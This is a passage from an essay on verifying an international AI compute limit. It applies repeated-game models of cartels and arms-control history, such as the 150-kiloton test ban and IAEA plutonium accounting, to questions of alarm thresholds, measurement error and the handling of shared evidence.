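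Porter looked for the best rule of the Green–Porter type in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* (1981, published in a journal in 1983). The economist David Pearce, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2005), reports that Porter often found it best to make the punishment permanent. In the earlier table, a permanent punishment was always worse than a short one, but that table held the trigger fixed. A cartel that can choose both the trigger and the length will often pair the harshest punishment with a trigger that honest firms rarely set off.

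Porter also found that the firms should generally agree to produce more than the amount that would maximise their joint profit. A small increase from that level barely lowers joint profit but reduces what each firm could gain by cheating. The best output stays the same or rises as demand becomes noisier or as more firms join, and with very many firms it reaches the competitive level.

The same trade-off applies to a limit on AI. In a hypothetical case, a looser cap lowers the gain from restraint from 1.5 to 1.2 and the temptation from 0.7 to 0.3, without changing the odds of detection. If q is 0.32 and p is 0.05, the strict cap yields more, 1.37 against 1.14. If p is 0.15, the looser cap yields more, 0.94 against 0.88. A government that wants a tighter limit therefore has a reason to pay for better monitoring first.

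In *Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring* (1986), Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti stopped assuming that a price war had to be a spell of ordinary competition. The best symmetric scheme they found has only two modes. After each period, the firms start either the best available pattern of play or the worst, and no pattern in between does better. Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007) that firms in the price-war mode produce far more than they would in ordinary competition, because a very low price makes a return to collusion more likely.

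Intermediate punishments are worth avoiding because they require a wider trigger. In the second table, raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% adds borderline readings that are 4.9 times as likely after a breach as after compliance, while the extreme readings that already trigger punishment at 1% are 12.5 times as likely. For the same deterrence, a harsher response to only the extreme readings therefore harms honest states less than a mild response to both.

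*Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) extended the idea beyond cartels and called it the "bang-bang" property. It showed that, under certain conditions, the value of continuing an efficient equilibrium after any history must lie at an extreme of what the players could achieve. The result does not rule out fixed suspensions when the alarm is a plain yes or no. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.32, a public lottery that ends the agreement for good after 21% of alarms gives the same 1.37 as suspending it for 2.2 periods after every alarm.

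For AI, the case for the most extreme rule is weaker than these results suggest, because it depends on knowing how often honest states produce extreme readings. If a period is a quarter, a false-alarm rate of 0.3% means one false alarm in about 83 years, and no trial could confirm that. Suppose that in 1% of quarters an unforeseen event, such as a new smelter starting up, produces an extreme reading. The strictest rule then no longer deters violations, even with a permanent suspension. The 5% trigger with a three-period suspension still does and is worth 1.31, as does a 1% trigger with a seven-period suspension, which is worth 1.37. So a designer should probably choose a stricter trigger and a longer suspension than caution first suggests, but not go as far as the theoretical optimum.

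### When faster reactions destroy restraint

With perfect monitoring, it would be right to want evidence in real time and an immediate response, since a cheat would have less time to profit. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom showed that lower interest rates, shorter periods between decisions, and shorter delays before information comes out have equivalent effects when monitoring is perfect, but different effects when evidence is noisy. A designer working with noisy evidence might therefore deliberately delay its release.

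Sannikov and Skrzypacz went further. They proved that two firms selling the same product cannot sustain any collusion at all in the limit, as the time between their decisions shrinks to nothing, if three conditions hold:

- noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events;
- the firms can respond to it quickly;
- the information depends only on total output, so it cannot show which firm cheated.

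The proof depends on how evidence builds up. Halving the time between decisions halves what a firm can gain by cheating before the next one, but it also gives the firms less evidence each time they decide whether to start a price war. Testing two short periods separately produces more errors than testing their combined evidence once. As the periods shrink, the false alarms that firms must accept to deter cheating grow out of proportion to the gains from colluding, until the price wars wipe out all of those gains.

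In the bell-curve example, restraint is worth less when the states make decisions more often. If the original period is a quarter, the discount factor of 0.9 means that the states discount the future by about a third each year. If evidence accumulates evenly and the states use the best trigger and punishment for each decision frequency, restraint is worth 1.46 with quarterly decisions, 1.37 with monthly ones and 1.04 with weekly ones. With daily decisions, no trigger and punishment can sustain this limit, even though the states see the same evidence over the quarter.

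Waiting longer between decisions helps only up to a point. Annual decisions would bring the value close to the full 1.5. If decisions came more than about two years and eight months apart, cheating would be worthwhile even if detection were certain, because the punishment would come too late to deter it. Sannikov and Skrzypacz likewise find that collusion works best at an intermediate interval. For AI, the interval may need to be much shorter than these figures imply, because a breakthrough could come between reviews.

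Quarterly reviews work only if the states cannot change course between reviews or do not see the evidence until the review. If they see the evidence every day, a promise to act on it only once a quarter would not enforce itself. A state that saw reassuring readings in the first two months could cheat in the third with less risk of a suspension, while one that saw worrying readings would hold back to avoid a suspension. Each would also expect the other to help bring bad readings back into line, so each would cheat more from the beginning.

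According to Sannikov and Skrzypacz, the cartel that sold lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, ran into this difficulty. Its members first agreed on a target price. When the price fell, European producers blamed the American firm ADM. ADM was in fact overproducing, but they could not prove it from the price alone, and a new target price would have had the same weakness. The cartel instead had its trade association collect output figures from each company every month, and required any firm that had sold too much to buy lysine from those that had sold too little. Members now relied on monthly figures instead of a continuous stream of prices, and could see which firm was responsible.

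An AI agreement would only partly meet the three conditions. A government with a large cluster can respond quickly by moving chips from serving customers to training a model, which takes far less time than building a new site. Whether the evidence identifies the cheat depends on its source. A meter at a declared Chinese site can reveal cheating only by China, whereas a gap in the world's chip records may not show which country has the missing chips.

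The kind of evidence may matter most. Evidence can drift continuously, like estimates of a country's total electricity use, or arrive as a sudden event, such as an inspector finding an undeclared hall or an engineer handing over documents. Sannikov and Skrzypacz compare their result with that of Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, whose signals arrive at random moments. If each event is a sign of cheating, some cooperation survives no matter how quickly the parties can act. Shortening the period makes an event less likely by the same proportion whether the parties comply or cheat, so the likelihood ratio does not change.

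If states watch for signs of compliance and treat their absence as the warning, frequent decisions make cooperation impossible. A day without a sign is almost as likely under compliance as under cheating, so punishing it would mean punishing honest states nearly all the time. A state that receives irregular assurances from a rival's laboratories should therefore not treat each day's silence as a breach. It can respond at once if it discovers an undeclared data hall, but it should let evidence from slowly drifting estimates accumulate until a scheduled review.

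## Setting a compute limit with room for measurement error

Much of the evidence at a scheduled review will be numerical, such as one government's estimate of how much computing the other used for training. The states need to agree beforehand how far above the limit that estimate can be before it counts as a breach. The margin can't be zero. About half of all measurement errors are overestimates, so an honest state that uses its full allowance will appear to exceed it about half the time.

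So the agreement also needs an alarm line somewhat above the limit. The gap between the two is the tolerance band, and the parties do not treat a measured excess within it as a breach.

### Placing the alarm line

Suppose each state may use a fixed amount of computing for training each month, and its rival estimates how much it used with a normally distributed error. To keep the arithmetic easy, assume the error's standard deviation is 10% of the limit. If a state uses exactly its allowance, the estimate will be at least 1.645 standard deviations too high in 5% of months. A rival that accepts a 5% false-alarm rate would therefore treat an estimate as a violation only if it is at least 16.5% above the limit.

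Fairly large breaches then often go unnoticed. A state that exceeds the limit by about 12% sets off the alarm in only 32% of months, the same detection probability as in the earlier tables. The chance of detection reaches 95% only when the state exceeds the limit by about 33%, which puts its true use as far above the alarm line as that line is above the limit.

| Alarm line above the limit | False alarms | Chance of catching a 10% excess | 20% excess | 30% excess |
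|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 84% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| 16.5% | 5% | 26% | 64% | 91% |
| 23.3% | 1% | 9% | 37% | 75% |

With instruments of this quality, any threshold low enough to detect most 10% breaches will also produce false alarms about honest states fairly often, and each false alarm may lead to a suspension that affects both sides. An honest state can reduce its false-alarm rate from 5% to 1.6% by aiming to use 5% less than its allowance.

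Averaging helps a good deal when the errors are independent. Over 12 monthly readings, the standard deviation falls to 2.9% of the limit, the alarm line to 4.7% above the limit, and the excess that the states would catch 95% of the time from 33% to about 9.5%. But the states have to wait a year for the result, and averaging can hide a short violation. A state that runs 33% over in one month and complies in the other eleven raises its yearly average by less than 3%, so the yearly test would catch it only 24% of the time.

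Averaging does not reduce a systematic bias, an error that is the same in every reading. If the instruments always read too high by 5% of the limit, a state that uses exactly its allowance would set off the alarm 13% of the time with monthly readings, instead of 5%, and 53% of the time with the yearly average and its lower alarm line. If the instruments read too low by the same amount, the yearly test would detect a 9.5% excess less than half the time.

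### Why AI compute is hard to count

Because no meter counts the operations in a training run, a verifier has to estimate them by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, the time they ran and their utilisation, which is the share of the rated speed that a job actually achieves. Independent percentage errors in these factors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the chip count is off by 3%, the running time by 2% and the utilisation by 9%, the total is off by about 10%. Halving the utilisation error would bring the total error below 6%, whereas halving the chip count error would barely reduce it.

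An operator may also have reason to misstate utilisation. Baker and colleagues describe a form of "compute accounting" in which trusted machines check that declared jobs are reproducible, and the verifier compares the jobs' combined compute with a total estimated from instruments such as power meters. An operator could overstate how long a permitted job took by claiming that it ran inefficiently, and use the extra time for something else. To rule this out, the verifier must know how fast the job could have run. Baker and colleagues list estimating this speed among the open research problems.

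Chips work faster with less precise numbers. Nvidia rates the H100 at about twice as many operations a second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, so a verifier who assumes 16-bit arithmetic for an 8-bit run could miss half the operations. The agreement also has to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one, and whether an operation counts again when the software repeats it.

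An agreement also has to specify which sites to count, because a distributed training run could combine sites of only about 5,000 chips each, in Scher and Thiergart's example. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that splitting a run this way loses little efficiency, so their proposals cover small data centres as well as large ones. If an agreement exempts small sites, every measurement will omit any training done there.

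The word "training" is also ambiguous. Developers first train a model on a very large body of data (pre-training) and then refine it (post-training). Post-training often includes having the model generate answers, which is inference, and reinforcing the good ones. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training but say that future agreements may need to focus on post-training or inference. A developer that chooses its own labels will be tempted to use whichever one doesn't count towards the cap.

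Most of these problems of definition and coverage lead to undercounting, and the observed state controls some of them. Changing the width of the band can't correct for that, so the parties have to settle the definitions in the text of the agreement and calibrate their instruments against computing workloads of known size.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union spent more than a decade arguing over a limit of this kind. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974, promising to keep underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) write in *The Politics of Verification* that the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon first proposed 100 in Moscow, but the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. Officials believed seismic stations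 outside the testing country could monitor any of these three limits.

The two sides also allowed for mistakes by the tester. Designers cannot predict a weapon's yield exactly, and the Soviet side raised the possibility of an accidental breach. The Nuclear Museum gives the example of a weapon that exceeds its predicted yield of 145 kilotons. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a short history from the Federation of American Scientists, reprints the understanding that followed. "One or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, but they would be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. The United States added that it would review each breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit. People came to call this the "whoops" clause. An AI agreement might benefit from a similar clause, because a developer's own systems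 could use computing power without the developer's knowledge.

Mistakes by the observer caused far more trouble, mostly because of geology. American analysts converted seismic waves into yields with a formula based on American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of a blast's energy, while the cold, solid rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it strongly, so the same bomb looked bigger in Kazakhstan. The Americans had known about the problem since the 1960s. When they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

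Both states began to observe the limit in 1976, and the US Air Force soon reported Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested in private, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 a scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed correcting for geology, but it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. Van der Vink and Paine blame this choice for the accusations of "likely" violations that Washington repeated from 1981 until 1990.

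Opinion outside the government was split. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations as a fact, while Evernden and Marsh (1987) argued in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that ignoring the geology had led to false claims of cheating. Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral, since they favoured further limits on testing, but the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, read the data much as they did. Its *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many seemed to exceed the limit.

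The Office of Technology Assessment compared the treaty to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Police don't ticket a driver for a radar reading of 58.7, but they do for one above 65. By that standard, a reading would have to reach about 180 to 190 kilotons to show that a violation had probably occurred.

Whether such a line is fair depends on how accurate the instruments are. The US government described its estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. With errors that wide, more than a quarter of permitted tests at the limit would read above 185 kilotons. Seismologists could already measure tests in Nevada to within a factor of 1.3, and at that accuracy only about 6% would read that high.

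The Office of Technology Assessment thought that calibration could make measurements of Soviet tests similarly accurate. Each side would learn how seismic waves travelled through its rival's rock by studying explosions there whose yield was already known or which it had been allowed to measure independently. The original treaty called for the two sides to exchange such data on ratification. The Senate delayed ratification, partly because some senators doubted the yield estimates, and it was June 1988 before the two sides exchanged the data that might have improved those estimates.

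That year the two states also tried out measuring methods at each other's test sites, in the Joint Verification Experiment. The Reagan administration preferred CORRTEX, a system that times the shock wave as it crushes a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX measured 155 to 163 kilotons, which made the test an apparent American violation. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic instruments had measured the same explosion at 140. Although Washington had been slower to allow for measurement error in Soviet tests, the State Department declared this test in conformity with the treaty. It was probably right, since a method accurate to a factor of 1.3 would measure a 140-kiloton explosion as 155 or more about a fifth of the time.

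The treaty entered into force in December 1990 with new verification rules. According to FAS, these provided for CORRTEX-type measurements at any test planned above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection at any planned above 35, so the closest checks began far below the legal limit. An AI agreement could copy both ideas by starting inspections at a fraction of the cap and having each state run a training job of known size on its monitored chips so that the other could calibrate its meters.

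### Plutonium missing from the books

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has to find small losses in very large flows. At each stocktaking, it compares the amount of material a plant should hold, based on records of what came in and went out, with the amount measured there. The difference, called "material unaccounted for", is rarely zero even when nothing has been diverted, because every measurement has some error and material collects in pipes and tanks.

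The agency needs to know how large a difference should worry it. *Unsafeguardable Enriching Uranium and Reprocessing Spent Fuel* puts its benchmark, the "significant quantity", at 8 kilograms of plutonium, which the agency aims to detect within a month if the material is fresh and directly usable in a weapon. This is hardest at plants that handle material in bulk, including reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel.

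Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined these plants in a 1990 paper. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* calls it seminal and credits it with setting out the agency's technical and political obstacles in "simple yet stark terms". To illustrate the technical obstacle with round numbers, suppose a large plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it with an overall error of 1%, or 80 kilograms. A false-alarm rate of 5% puts the alarm threshold at 132 kilograms, and a theft would have to reach 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities, to have a 95% chance of being detected. The loss of one significant quantity would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%.

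If the plant balanced its plutonium accounts every month, and the error stayed at 1% of the smaller flow, the inspectors could detect a loss of 22 kilograms with the same confidence. That is still nearly three times the benchmark, which may itself be too high. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimates in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that a weapon needs between 1 and 6 kilograms of plutonium, depending on its yield and the builder's skill.

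The same thing can happen with chips. If inspectors can account for 95% of the work done at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the remaining 5% equals the output of 5,000 chips, enough to pass a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations in two months at the speeds assumed earlier. The band therefore has to be stated as an amount of computing as well as a percentage, or it will grow with the industry. Scher and Thiergart propose that each data centre show that it has too few unverified chip-hours left for a violation, but they admit that this is hard to do with most methods of distinguishing kinds of work.

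They also suggest relying less on records of chip use by having inspectors divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still send answers to users, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. An accounting error would then matter less, because the unrecorded chip-hours would be hard to combine.

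### Will states use up the slack?

One objection to a tolerance band is that states will treat its top as the real limit. The Office of Technology Assessment assumed that a country would test right up to the legal limit, and it warned that a country that wanted to cheat might risk one or two tests slightly above it and explain them away as accidents.

Arithmetic partly supports the objection. In the monthly example, suppose a state's gain is proportional to its excess. A punishment just severe enough to deter a 12% excess would still leave the state better off going about 6% over than complying, because the first few percent add little to the risk of an alarm. The punishment would have to be more than twice as severe to remove that gain as well. If the parties raise the alarm line by a percentage point without changing the punishment, the state's most profitable small excess also rises by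 a point.

Critics of the test ban treated the whole range of measurement error as room to cheat. The US Defense Department told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that a 300-kiloton test had less than 1 chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and that three in a row had about 1 chance in 64,000 of all being measured that low. Random error is as likely to exaggerate a breach as to hide it. A bias is more dangerous, but only if it favours the cheat and the cheat knows about it.

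The simplest remedy is to set the legal limit below the level the parties fear. For a 95% chance of catching a state that reaches the dangerous level, they would set the limit at 75% of that level if they relied on single monthly readings, or at 91% if they used a yearly average. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly advised keeping the threshold for nuclear tests away from yields where a small excess would be especially valuable.

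For AI, nobody knows the dangerous level nearly that precisely. The published ceilings cited above differ by a factor of a thousand, and the dangerous level falls as training methods improve. At the tenfold yearly gain in efficiency cited above, a margin of one-third would disappear in about six weeks. The parties would have to revise the limit often, however well they measured. Measuring more accurately would do more to deter small breaches than to make the limit itself safe.

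The states can also narrow the band as their instruments improve. The Office of Technology Assessment proposed this approach for nuclear tests. States would start with a limit of 10 kilotons, which existing methods could monitor well, but install a monitoring network designed for a limit of 1 or 2 kilotons. They would lower the limit once experience showed what the network could do. An AI agreement could begin with a loose limit and a wide band while the states calibrated their instruments.

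A high reading inside the band can require the state to explain it, much as the test ban provided for consultations. The state would have to open its job records or let the other side re-run part of a declared job, but neither side would suspend the limit. Requiring an explanation for every reading above the limit would be burdensome, because an honest state using its full allowance would owe one in 45% of months. If only readings at least 10% over the limit required an explanation, that state would owe one in 11% of months, or in about 5% if it aimed to stay 5% below its allowance. A state that cheated by small enough amounts to stay inside the band would have to give a false explanation every time, and repeated small excesses need a separate test.

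## Turning private suspicion into a finding both sides accept

A state can explain a high reading only if it knows that its rival has seen one. A shared meter shows the reading to both states. Satellite images, intercepted messages and tips from insiders are seen by only one side, yet they are the evidence most likely to reveal an undeclared site. If A acts on such evidence alone, B sees only A's response, as in the smelter example, and may take it for the first breach. The prospect of that misunderstanding can undermine an agreement before any evidence of a breach appears.

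### Why a state might ignore its own alarm

Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, shows the problem with a two-round game. In the first round, each state gets 2 if both keep the limit and 0 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other loses 1. The second round stands for the rest of the relationship, and in it each state either renews the limit or lets it lapse. Each gets 3 if both renew, 1 if both let it lapse, and 0 if they choose differently.

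Suppose the alarm goes off 5% of the time when neither state cheats and 90% of the time when one does. If the alarm is public, the states can agree to let the limit lapse whenever it goes off. A state that complies then expects a payoff of 2 + 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 4.9, and one that cheats expects 3 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.2, so both comply.

Now give each state its own private alarm about the other, just as accurate, with independent errors. The agreement comes apart in five steps:

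1. A's alarm goes off after the first round. A expected B to comply, so it blames noise.
2. B doesn't know about the alarm. B's own alarm about A has probably stayed silent, so there is a 95% chance that B will renew.
3. A expects 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 from renewing and only 0.05 from letting the limit lapse. It renews and ignores the alarm.
4. B can work this out in advance. Cheating now has no consequences, and it brings 3 + 3 = 6 instead of 5.
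5. A can reason in the same way about B. Both race in the first round, and each ends up with 3 instead of 5.

More accurate alarms don't solve this. Wolitzky's result holds no matter how rare the errors are, as long as they are independent and each state has a single best choice at every step. A state that is certain its rival is complying will dismiss even an alarm that is wrong one time in a million.

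Real governments are never that certain. But in this example A should let the limit lapse only if it thinks B is at least 75% likely to let it lapse too. Even if a cheating B would always do so, an alarm can make A that confident only if A already put the chance of cheating above about 13%. A private alarm is therefore worth acting on only if A already had serious doubts. Wolitzky notes that some equilibria create such doubts by having the players occasionally cheat at random, but these equilibria are delicate to construct.

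The states do better if each can guess what the other has seen. B knows that its smelter looks like a data centre from above, so it can expect A to be alarmed. It could announce the smelter and invite a visit before A has to decide anything.

Even when one side is certain that the other has cheated, the two still have to coordinate the punishment. *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring* (Kosenok 2005) studies two firms whose estimates of each other's output can be wrong only by a limited amount. An estimate too far from the agreed output proves cheating, but the cheat doesn't know what the other firm saw, so they cannot start a price war together. In Kosenok's solution, the firm that detects the cheating starts it alone by raising its output. The cheat infers what has happened from the increase, and both firms then compete permanently. If the errors are small enough, the firms earn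 the full cartel profit and need no more patience than under perfect monitoring. An inspector who found an undeclared hall of AI chips would have that kind of proof. Estimates from power records and satellite images have no such firm limit on their error, so retaliation based on them would be a much less clear signal.

### Reporting what each side saw

The obvious remedy is for the states to tell each other what they have seen. If both announce their readings at each review, and only these announcements can trigger a suspension, both know when it starts. *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Compte, 1998) and *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Kandori and Matsushima, 1998) proved that such communication can support cooperation among sufficiently patient players.

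A may not report its alarms honestly, because a suspension hurts A as well as B. A would rather keep quiet about an alarm it thinks is false, and Compte shows that this reluctance makes sanctions hard to enforce. The problem is smaller with three or more players, because the group may be able to detect a breach without everyone's report. In *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, Awaya and Krishna (2019) point out that the conditions behind both 1998 theorems require at least three players. An agreement between the United States and China alone would not meet them, although Compte finds that two players can almost always get close to an efficient outcome.

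In Awaya and Krishna's solution, the players report their private readings each period, and punishment becomes more likely when their reports match poorly. This works if the readings agree closely when everyone complies and less closely when someone cheats. A player who has cheated doesn't know what the others saw, so it cannot easily invent a matching report. For a high but fixed discount factor, Awaya and Krishna find conditions under which such reports achieve more than any arrangement without communication. They also give an example in which cheating makes the readings agree more closely, and communication doesn't help.

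At a declared cluster, two states could create the conditions this method needs by each installing its own meter. The readings should rise and fall together while both meters work properly, and a state that tampered with one would have to guess the other's reading to keep the two matched. The method is much less useful at an undeclared site, where A has images and B can offer only its own account.

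*The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2012) covers two players under weaker conditions. Each player's signals must statistically distinguish between every action the other might take. Every signal must be possible whatever the players do, and the game must leave room to reward or punish each player separately. If the two players send reports that are very unlikely to occur together, the reports don't show which player lied, so the scheme punishes both with a long spell of non-cooperation. *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2022) shows that two players generally don't need to exchange messages, provided that each can receive enough different signals.

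States could perhaps meet the condition on evidence for large clusters of chips, but not for algorithmic research, which looks much the same from outside whether or not it is permitted. These theorems also require a discount factor close to 1, which a government doesn't have if it expects the contest to be over in three years.

Real players also might not follow such strategies. Sugaya's 2012 proof builds on "belief-free" equilibria, in which each player is exactly indifferent between its options and can therefore let its private evidence decide. Barton (2026), in *(Ab)using Indifference*, proves that non-trivial equilibria of this type disappear if the players' preferences are even slightly private and their evidence is independent. An approaching election, for example, would be enough to make a government prefer one option and ignore the evidence. Barton adds that this problem is avoided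 if the evidence is slightly correlated or bears directly on a player's own payoff. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, finds that small changes in how opponents behave can also upset these equilibria. The general theorems show that private evidence need not rule out restraint, but the cross-checked meters would be of more practical use to a treaty drafter.

### Locking up the evidence

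Pearce and colleagues found a reason to delay releasing evidence even when it is public. Suppose the states make decisions monthly, with a discount factor of 0.99, a false-alarm probability of 15% and a detection probability of 32%. If they see each month's result at once, restraint is worth 0.88 with Gan's payoffs. They could instead lock up the results for two months and suspend the limit only if both months produced an alarm.

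Two honest states then face a false suspension with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% every two months. Cheating in one of the months raises the probability to 0.15 × 0.32 = 4.8%. Because the increase is so small, the suspension has to be much longer to deter cheating, about 27 months instead of 5, but restraint is now worth 1.19.

The improvement comes from using one threat to cover two months. Under monthly release, honest states bear an expected loss of g / (L − 1), here 0.62, every month. With pooling they bear the same loss once every two months. If the states pool T periods, the value of restraint is roughly

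v = G − g / (T × (L − 1)).

The number of periods can't grow without limit. If this agreement required three alarms in three months, even a permanent suspension would not deter cheating.

Pooling, like quarterly reviews, works only if neither state sees the results early. In Sugaya's year-long example, a complying player produces a good signal on 60% of days. A player who learned in the autumn that it already had enough good days could stop complying.

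States could seal the records of a joint meter or leave them with a neutral inspectorate. They can't stop themselves from looking at their own satellite images, so pooling works only for evidence they collect together.

A sealed record also gives a cheater time. If a breakout starts on the first day of a two-month cycle, it runs for two months before anyone sees the readings. In that time, 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform twice as many operations as a ceiling of 10²⁵ allows, and the window for responding may be shorter than two months. The inspectorate could break the seal early for extreme readings. Both states could then infer from an unbroken seal that nothing extreme had happened, which would restore some of the temptation to cheat a little, but that seems acceptable in exchange for earlier warning of a large breach.

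### Commissions and inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972 to handle questions about their first strategic arms agreements. Their delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year and kept their discussions confidential. In 1973 American officials saw what looked like new Soviet missile silos, which would have been a violation. The Soviet delegation replied that they were launch-control facilities, and further intelligence eventually persuaded the Americans. The Soviets, in turn, complained about large shelters that hid work on American silos. The Americans said the shelters protected against the weather, and later reduced their size by about half.

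The commission couldn't rule on a dispute, because it consisted only of the two parties. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the Soviet Union, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow an early-warning radar. Moscow claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space. The two sides argued until 1989, when the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation. Confidential talks had worked when the accused state had an innocent explanation or could easily change what it was doing. The planned US-China incident channel could host similar talks if the two governments gave it that job.

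A neutral inspectorate can add its own evidence to one country's suspicion and produce a finding that many governments accept, though the accused country may still reject it. In 1992 the IAEA's samples from North Korea suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The United States supplied satellite images of two suspected waste sites. The agency showed them to its board in February 1993, and the board backed a special inspection. North Korea refused the inspection and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

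The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The accused state cannot refuse, though it may shield unrelated secrets. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. The accuser has to name a site, which may expose its source, and a clean result would embarrass the accuser. The rules allow up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site. An operator could stop a forbidden training run and load permitted work well within that time, although removing thousands of chips unseen would be harder.

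States often want to reveal a rival's violation but hold back because the evidence would show how they obtained it. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson examined this problem in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), using data on intelligence that states gave to the IAEA. They found that when the agency became better at protecting secrets, states shared more intelligence with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. They also warned that this sharing gives well-informed states a subtle influence over the agency. China might well distrust an AI inspectorate that depended on American tips, so the inspectorate would need to confirm each tip with its own measurements.

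Rivals might also disclose in stages. Blume and Park show in *Quid pro quo* that two rivals can exchange information even if one is sure to lose when the other learns the truth. The rivals generally take turns, revealing a little at a time. A might begin with a blurred image and a location, and B might answer with the smelter's electricity contract. If that left doubts, A could show a sharper image in return for a visit.

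### When openness does harm

More information can also help a participant cheat. In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018), Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky started from several cartels that had deliberately kept their members' sales and prices private. They showed that privacy can sometimes sustain higher profits, because a firm that knows more about its rivals can choose a more profitable moment to cheat.

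Suppose the temptation to breach an AI agreement is 0.4 in half of all periods and 1.0 in the other half, depending on how close the rival is to a breakthrough. An expected penalty of 0.8 deters a state that can't tell these periods apart, because its average temptation is 0.7. If monitoring reveals the rival's progress, the state will cheat whenever the temptation is 1.0. Monitors should therefore report whether a rival is complying and reveal as little as possible about its research progress.

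Wolitzky's lecture describes the extreme version, a "blind game" in which a mediator sees all the evidence, the players see none of it, and the mediator privately tells each player what to do. Any equilibrium outcome the players could reach by watching one another is also possible in the blind game. That is a reason to let an inspectorate that both states trust publish its findings but withhold the underlying data.

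Such an inspectorate still couldn't make up for weak evidence. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a limit that applies to public and private monitoring alike:

gain from cheating ≤ √(δ / (1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs).

For a simple alarm, detectability is (q − p)² / (p(1 − p)), where q is the probability that the alarm sounds when there is a breach and p is the probability that it sounds when there is none. If the alarm catches 32% of breaches, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 15% cuts detectability from 1.53 to 0.23. The states could offset this drop with more patience or with larger swings between reward and punishment, but better communication would not raise the limit.

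Monitoring can also make a state easier to attack. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure a rival of compliance but not so much that it threatens the monitored state's security, and often no level of monitoring does both. They find evidence of this trade-off in the great-power rivalry between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had reason to suspect the UN weapons inspections, since American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US intelligence had used them as cover for spying.

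A register of data centres would also be a list of targets for sabotage or missiles, and a device that logs what chips compute might leak the design of a model. A single power meter for a whole facility reveals far less about the work inside. Declaring the location of a very large site adds little risk, since satellites can probably find it anyway. The trade-off is worst for sites below about 10 megawatts, where secrecy still protects the owner and a rival most needs a declaration.

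## Forgiving mistakes without inviting cheating

Some alarms will be false however well the states share their evidence, and the damage they do depends on how each state responds to the other. The best-known rule for responding is tit for tat, in which a state keeps the limit at first and then copies its rival's last observed move. Tit for tat won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but players in those tournaments saw each other's moves perfectly, and the rule works badly when there are mistakes.

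### How one misreading becomes a feud

Suppose both states use tit for tat, and A misreads B's compliance in period 2 as racing. Neither makes another mistake.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | keeps | keeps | races | keeps | races | keeps |
| B | keeps | keeps | keeps | races | keeps | races |

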